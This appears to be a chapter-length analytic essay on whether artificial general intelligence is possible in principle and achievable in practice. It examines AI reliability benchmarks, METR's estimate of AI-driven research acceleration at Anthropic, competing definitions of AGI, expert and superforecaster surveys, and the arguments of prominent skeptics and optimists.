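A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still make mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, each based on one that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average for the five fell to 86%.

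Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it sometimes performs. Their own exam overrepresents failures because they built it from known mistakes, so models should do better on easy questions that weren't chosen for being hard for them.

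Small error rates matter most in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 50-step job without an error only 22% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they notice many of them and go back and fix them. An agent that did the same would finish the job correctly much more often, which is one reason a score on single questions is a poor guide to performance over a week of work.

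Unreliability is a serious obstacle to using AI, and it is evidence against the claim that today's systems match people. But it is very weak evidence that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. If a model answers a question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, a machine can answer that question, and the remaining problem is making it do so consistently.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

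Companies already use AI to build better AI, which could reduce the effort of discovering how to build AGI, the hardest part of the project to estimate. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that overall progress would probably speed up less than individual researchers' work, because AI research has many bottlenecks.

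METR has published the most detailed outside study of this effect, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main estimates:

- Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
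- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.
- Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though METR calls this very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it also includes METR's reasons for thinking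 that AI is responsible for most of the continuing speedup. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The public evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the index scores and suggested that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration to about 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, extending the past year's trend would assume that a single jump repeats every year.

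Anthropic was slightly more cautious in public than in private. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because a doubling due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

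Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor L and computing power for experiments C. In her simple model, the two matter equally:

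rate of algorithmic improvement ∝ L^½ × C^½

With C unchanged, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra squares the increase in the rate because of an assumption about how much experiments matter.

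Direct experiments have so far measured narrower effects. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task and compared the two models with each other, not with working without AI.

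Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Any speedup in AI research from using AI is evidence about when AGI might be achievable in practice. It is not evidence that AGI is possible in principle, because research can speed up even if its goal is impossible.

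### Claims that AGI has arrived

If AGI already existed, that would prove it was possible. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, Scientific American) reports that OpenAI presented the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026 as a sign that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Whether such a claim helps settle the question depends on what the speaker means by AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses an undemanding definition of AGI. He thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. By his definition, AGI already exists and is therefore possible. But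 this does not settle whether a machine could be as capable as a person, because a system can be general in his sense and worse than people at almost everything.

Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, sets a harder test. He says a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer simple questions. Current systems fail this test, but it concerns how a system gets its abilities rather than what it can do. If AGI means matching people across cognitive tasks, a machine that did so after reading a million times as much as a person would fail Bach's test and still be an AGI.

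| What "AGI has arrived" means | Do current systems qualify? | What it would settle about a machine that matches people |
|---|---|---|
| A system can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes | Very little |
| A system matches people across most cognitive tasks | Disputed; it depends on the tasks and the standard | It is possible in principle and achievable in practice |
| A system matches people across all cognitive tasks | No | The same, with no exceptions |
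| A system matches people and learns as efficiently as they do | No | The same, and at a modest cost in training data |
| A system matches people and is conscious | Tests of performance cannot show this | The same, if anyone could establish it |

Majumdar's definition helps with the dispute over "most", because the mix of tasks can change the verdict. If half of a researcher's work were checking training runs and half were complex inference coding, OpenAI's agents would succeed at about 52% of it. If nine-tenths were checking, they would succeed at 74%. Neither figure can show that the agents match people until someone has measured how often people succeed at the same work.

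Ben Goertzel, another founder of the field, says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first half of that remark is a considerable concession on the question of principle, because a machine does not have to exceed Goertzel to be an AGI. Someone who believes that no machine could ever match people has to name a cognitive task that people can do and machines never will. Unrestricted conversation and finding new mathematics are no longer good candidates. Current systems can already do the remaining tasks, such as choosing what to research or judging an argument, though badly.

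## What experts say when they are surveyed

Experts disagree about how far today's systems are from AGI, and researchers have polled them repeatedly. The best-known polls mostly ask when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible in principle. The dates depend heavily on how the pollsters define the milestone, what respondents have to assume, and whether they can answer "never".

### Two polls that allowed "never"

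In 2006 the AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth summer project. The audience included all the project's surviving participants, other prominent AI researchers and some graduate students. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "never", 50 chose more than fifty years, and 23 expected it sooner. The organizers never published the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports them.

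That vote seems to overstate how many experts thought AGI impossible. Two in five voted "never", but in another vote the same day, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. The second vote had 13 fewer voters, far too few to explain the drop from 50 "never" votes to 15. The first vote's standard, "every other aspect of human intelligence", is very demanding, and someone could doubt that machines will ever meet it while still expecting them to think.

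Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, including the 100 most cited AI authors and members of a Greek AI association, and 170 replied (31%). The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences on AGI. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and they had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each of three probabilities, they gave the year by which such a machine would be that likely to exist, or ticked "never".

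| Probability | Median year | Ticked "never" | What ticking "never" implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) | Less than a 10% chance that it will ever exist |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) | Less than an even chance |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) | Less than a 90% chance |

The 28 people in the bottom row thought there was a more than 10% chance that the machine would never exist, but most of them did not think it was impossible. The middle row is the fairest comparison with 2006 because it counts the people who thought "never" was more likely than not. They were 4% of respondents, compared with 41% at AI@50. The people, the milestone and the form of the answer had all changed, so nobody can tell how much of the difference reflects a change of opinion.

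Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. If everyone else gave a year for 90% probability, the 2075 figure is the median of 142 answers. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median to the year that 60% of the dated answers fall below, which is probably some years after 2075.

Respondents may also have misread the questions. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches, yet only 7 gave the machine less than even odds. More than 20 people therefore gave at least even odds to a machine that they also said no method would help to build.

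People who think the subject is confused may not answer surveys about it. Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply. Three did. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to be sure.

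Even a clear "never" is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible in principle, because respondents may give that answer if they expect AGI to cost too much or governments to ban it. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue, which excludes only some of these reasons. AI researchers have no special evidence about whether the brain contains a process that no computer can calculate. Their opinions on that question mostly reflect theoretical arguments that anyone can examine, so someone who has already weighed those arguments learns little more from a survey.

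### Other milestones and other respondents

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suspected that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were unusually optimistic, so he polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports the answers of the 80 who replied. None expected "superintelligence" within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so a respondent could answer "never" and still expect AGI soon.

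In 2017, Walsh asked about the same milestone as Müller and Bostrom, surveying 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Part of the difference comes from who was surveyed. Müller and Bostrom's AGI conference group had a median of 2040, while their group of most cited authors had a median of 2050. The answer format may also matter. Walsh offered a short list of dates, which included "never" but nothing between 2050 and 2075, and calculated the medians by interpolation.

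In 2017 the news readers gave 2039, a much earlier date for the machine than the experts gave. They may not represent the public, because they had followed a link in an article about an AI program beating top poker players, which may have attracted people impressed by AI.

Experts' forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the question is about most tasks or nearly all of them. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, but thought it would take 50 years to reach 99%. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two.

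### All tasks and all occupations

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. For the first, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each round asked about two milestones:

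- **High-level machine intelligence.** Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor.** For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The 2023 instructions for both milestones were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job would count even if employers preferred to keep people in it. The questions are therefore close to being about what is achievable in practice, although "more cheaply" adds a price condition. Both milestones are also stricter than AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to beat people, not just match them.

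| Round | Number who answered | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the two questions were asked differently. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one that they thought would be among the last to be taken over by machines. In an earlier version of the paper,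 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have predicted adoption despite being told not to.

The way the question was asked also made a large difference. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and asked the other half how probable the outcome was within a given number of years. In 2023 the answers from the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, and those from the second group put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines the two. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

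None of these questions had a box for "never", but some people wrote it in. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded such answers as 100,000,000 years, which keeps the doubters in the average, whereas Müller and Bostrom's method leaves them out. Respondents asked for probabilities by fixed dates could not write in "never". Suppose someone gives 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 30% within 40, and thinks the chance will never exceed 35%. AI Impacts fitted each person's three answers with a type of curve that always rises to 100%, so the resulting forecast treats this person as certain that the machines will eventually be built.

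Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was launched, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. The more distant forecasts seem to be much more sensitive to recent news, or less firmly grounded.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. Most respondents seemed unaware of how much their colleagues' views varied, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

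AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon".

### The AAAI question about one route

In March 2025 AAAI published the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which 24 experienced researchers wrote with the help of a survey with 475 respondents. About a fifth of the respondents were students, two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and just over half were in North America. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the most frequently quoted result, that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

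This question is about one route to AGI. It gives no date and isn't about whether AGI will ever exist, so it didn't need a "never" option. A researcher who expects a new learning algorithm to produce AGI by 2035 should answer "very unlikely", and so should one who thinks AGI is impossible. The survey therefore does not show that 76% of researchers doubt AGI is achievable in practice.

Other answers suggest that many respondents had a different route in mind. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Respondents could skip topics, and only a little over 55% answered this one, so the survey's percentages do not always describe all 475 people.

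The 76% figure is also hard to apply to later systems because "current approaches" meant those of 2024 and early 2025. If developers reach AGI by adding new training methods to larger language models, people will disagree about whether the majority was wrong.

### The 2026 panel and its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the answers in a June post, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The post does not give the number who answered the AGI question, but 264 panelists completed both this survey and the first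 one.

The institute's definition of AGI has two parts:

1. A commercially available system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The definition sets the bar well above an average worker, but it leaves out physical work and allows some failures. A footnote to the same post instead describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

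The published medians are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median respondent in each group gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecast by 80% gives a rough version without the assumption:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Chance without that assumption |
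|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Without the assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. This date is approximate because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI is impossible or never exists, but also the chance that it arrives after 2100, is too expensive, is not sold by any company, or is not recognized by most of the panel. Recognition could be a real obstacle, since people looking at the same systems in 2026 disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

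Asking forecasters to predict a panel's opinion has caused confusion before. In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that these are different quantities. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, acknowledges that the institute changed its wording. The 2026 question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

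### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but some shorter forecasts have come due. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI, and forecasters underestimated progress on all of them:

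| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

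A 2.3% event happens about once in 43 times, so one surprise would prove little. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, though they are not independent, since all four depended on how quickly language models improved. The forecasters overestimated progress in at least one other field. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

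Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

More recent forecasts have also been too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets could be harder.

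In the spring 2026 wave, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters expected this by 2028. Ramez Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores had passed 26 hours by September 2026, though METR had not measured that figure directly.

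The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 also seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. On average, they put a 50% chance of AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in 2050. Only three years after the survey, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. This one early proof does not refute the forecast, which left some probability for 2026, and Claude did not work alone. The same respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last that machines would take over.

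These misses suggest that experts' dates for AGI may also be too late, but the inference is uncertain. Most of the forecasts that can be judged so far are about tests with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. AGI also requires kinds of work in which progress has been slower. Forecasters could underestimate progress in mathematics and still overestimate it in office work or in choosing what to research.

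A good short-term record also does not show whose long-term forecasts deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the domain experts at 9%.

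## How skeptics and optimists move between the two questions

A survey median doesn't show why people answered as they did. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who thinks it needs one more discovery might both say in a survey that it won't arrive by 2035, but only the second would change their mind if the discovery came. The labels "skeptic" and "optimist" are vague for the same reason. Most prominent skeptics agree with optimists that AGI is possible in principle. The two groups disagree about what follows from that, and people in both sometimes draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

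### What prominent skeptics and optimists claim

Few people argue that AGI is impossible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith come closest, but they argue only that no one could ever build it. Others use words that sound stronger than their claims. The computer scientist Cal Newport's first point in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI", which is a claim about two companies and a machine well beyond AGI.

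In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, David Deutsch argued that the universality of computation means AGI must be possible, but that the field had made no progress in sixty years. His 1985 paper on the principle that supports the simulation argument was less confident, because it left open whether nature obeys that principle. In the essay, he wrote that researchers lacked a theory of how minds create new explanations. As an example, he said he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but the year 2000 did not surprise him, because he understood how calendars work and was not just extending a pattern. He allowed that a single idea might be all that was needed, though it would have to be one of the best ever, and he did not predict when AGI would arrive.

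Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects large language models as a route to AGI. He considers them a dead end and left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He told an audience in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", which learn to predict what happens in the physical world and what an action would change, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes how little the dangers of AI worry him, but that lack of worry is compatible with trying to build AGI.

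LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out his supporting calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has taken in about 115 terabytes through the optic nerves, at some 2 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours.

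The figures support this conclusion less than they seem to. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still have general intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world by touching things and moving around, which a text-only model also cannot do. That is a reasonable argument, but it is about the kind of experience a machine needs rather than the amount of data.

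François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, also wants a different route. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it has, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with automatic programming. Both men have based companies on other methods, which suggests they think AGI is achievable in practice. But LeCun is cautious about timing. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that LeCun's best case is evidence within five years that his approach is on the right track.

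Another group objects mainly to the speed that optimists predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as other general-purpose technologies have. They think that inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. They don't claim that progress in AI will stop. Much of their argument is about what happens after machines become capable, so their forecast of slow economic change could still be right even if AGI arrived in 2029. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood their view.

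The philosopher Dan Williams generalizes this position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), which describes a set of beliefs common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, then quickly surpass the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief includes a direction of change, a speed and a scale. Williams leans toward skepticism, but he thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, patchier and more gradual, and he considers none of these arguments decisive.

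That description fits Narayanan and Kapoor well but LeCun and Deutsch less well, because someone who calls language models a dead end is disputing the direction of current research, not only its speed. Williams also gives a general reason for doubt, that extraordinary changes rarely happen. This counts more against the prediction of a sudden transformation of the world than against the prediction of a machine that matches people at cognitive tasks, which might take years to have much effect.

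Demis Hassabis, by contrast, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years.

### From "no law forbids it" to "it will come"

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch wrote that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He thinks nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, so he did not infer that people will acquire the knowledge they need. Others, including some skeptics, assume the necessary knowledge will come. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, yet grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe".

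Not everything that is possible in principle will be achieved in practice. Nobody is going to finish Dennett's list of conversations, and nobody makes a living by turning bismuth into gold, although physicists know how. Optimists can reply that AGI is a much better prospect than either, because the human brain is a compact working example of general intelligence and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep trying. This is a good reply, but it assumes that companies will keep trying and that no obstacle will last.

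Those assumptions can change a forecast a great deal, even though the laws of physics stay the same. Suppose that in every year without AGI, people have a 1% chance of building it (forecasters call this yearly chance a hazard rate). The probability that they have built it is then 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years. But if funding falls or promising ideas run out, so that the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the probability that they ever build it is only about 18%.

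People can also shift from "possible" to "likely". A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten accuses believers in AGI of switching between saying it is unlikely but likely enough to act on and saying it is overwhelmingly likely. Another reader answers that the two claims often come from different people. Someone who believes the chance is 90% may also fairly argue for "at least 10%" if 10% is enough to justify a policy. This answers the accusation for most individuals, but not for anyone who wins agreement to 10% and then recommends something that makes sense only at 90%.

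### From "it will come" to "soon"

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon needs evidence about the rate of progress. Hassabis quickly shortened his forecast in 2026. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he called AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so the exact sequence is disputed.

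澎湃新闻 reports that the latest change is based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis runs. Better predictions of how drugs bind to proteins are valuable, but they are weak evidence about when a machine will match people at everything else. Hassabis also sets a high standard for AGI. He has proposed a test that almost no human could pass, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Other company leaders give similar dates for different achievements, and Kanchwala remarks that agreement on a number doesn't prove it right. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

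METR's time horizons are better evidence about rates, but a rate implies a date only if someone also specifies how long a horizon AGI requires. In November 2026 the 50% horizon was about one working week and doubling every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working year in about 20 months and ten working years in about 32 months. Requiring a horizon ten times as long would therefore delay AGI by only a year, which helps to explain why people who trust the trend give such early dates.

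The date depends far more on whether the trend covers every ability AGI needs, and METR's tasks test little of the judgment needed to choose what to research. Optimists can fairly answer that models have been improving at nearly everything researchers measure. But they still need to show that the abilities that are hard to measure are improving at a similar rate, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

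### From "this route fails" to "AGI is far away"

The Effective Altruism Forum post reaches its figure of less than 1 in 1,000 by criticizing one route. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the computer game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top level. Even at the post's generous estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional, the person would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

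Developers hope to make up the difference with more data and computing power, and the post gives several reasons why they can't. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the increase developers have already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The post also argues that AI systems cannot learn from video as they learn from text, that many skills, such as psychotherapy, leave almost no records to train on, and that conditions keep changing after training ends. It adds that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That last point is out of date, but the others may still be sound.

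Even if these arguments are correct, they show that enlarging current systems won't be enough, but not how long it would take someone to find a better method. On learning from video, the post says "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't also be 99.9% sure that it won't be solved within seven years.

The post's number could come from multiplying probabilities. If five independent obstacles each had a 25% chance of being overcome by 2032, the chance of overcoming all five would be about 1 in 1,000. But these obstacles are not independent, because one discovery could remove several of them at once. For example, a method that learned from as little experience as a person does would use less computing power, need fewer records and adapt more quickly to change.

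How soon might someone find such a method? The blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted T years will typically last about T more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that a wait which has already lasted T years will end within the next t years is:

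t / (T + t)

| Last idea of the size needed | Years since (T) | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural network, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

From the top two rows, Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer or deep learning should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that the field now has many more researchers, and that companies already own the computers they could use to scale up a new design quickly. He also expects them to search hard for alternatives if language models stop improving. Existing candidates include LeCun's world models and, as IT之家 mentions, a proposal by Tom Zahavy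 of DeepMind to let AI systems build physical intuition by acting in virtual environments.

This is the best reply to the skeptics' step, but the rule is crude and the answer depends on which row of the table is used. Deutsch would probably say that the missing idea is bigger than any in the table. The rule also covers any idea of a given size, whether or not it would lead to AGI. If only one in three would, the 25% chance falls to about 8%. Still, the rule would give the post's figure of 1 in 1,000 over seven years only if the last comparable idea were about 7,000 years old.

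A 2026 preprint by Solomon Shalom Lijo tries to rescue the argument from several obstacles. Lijo describes four:

- the energy and computing power required
- the long development and shared culture from which people learn
- the ability to generalize about causes from bodily experience
- the lack of any specification of what exceeding human intelligence would mean

None of these obstacles is fatal alone, but Lijo argues that easing one makes another harder to overcome, so it isn't enough for critics to answer them one at a time. For instance, giving a machine a robot's body might supply the missing experience but take a great deal of energy and time.

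Lijo claims only that current paradigms cannot produce AGI in less than ten years, and explicitly does not claim that AGI is impossible in principle. An argument of this kind can't go much further, because people overcome the first three obstacles together, on 20 watts and within one childhood, so overcoming one doesn't inherently rule out overcoming the others. The fourth obstacle doesn't apply to AGI as defined here, which only has to match people. Lijo also says what would refute the thesis, including a system that learns from few enough examples or transfers its skills to new tasks without retraining.

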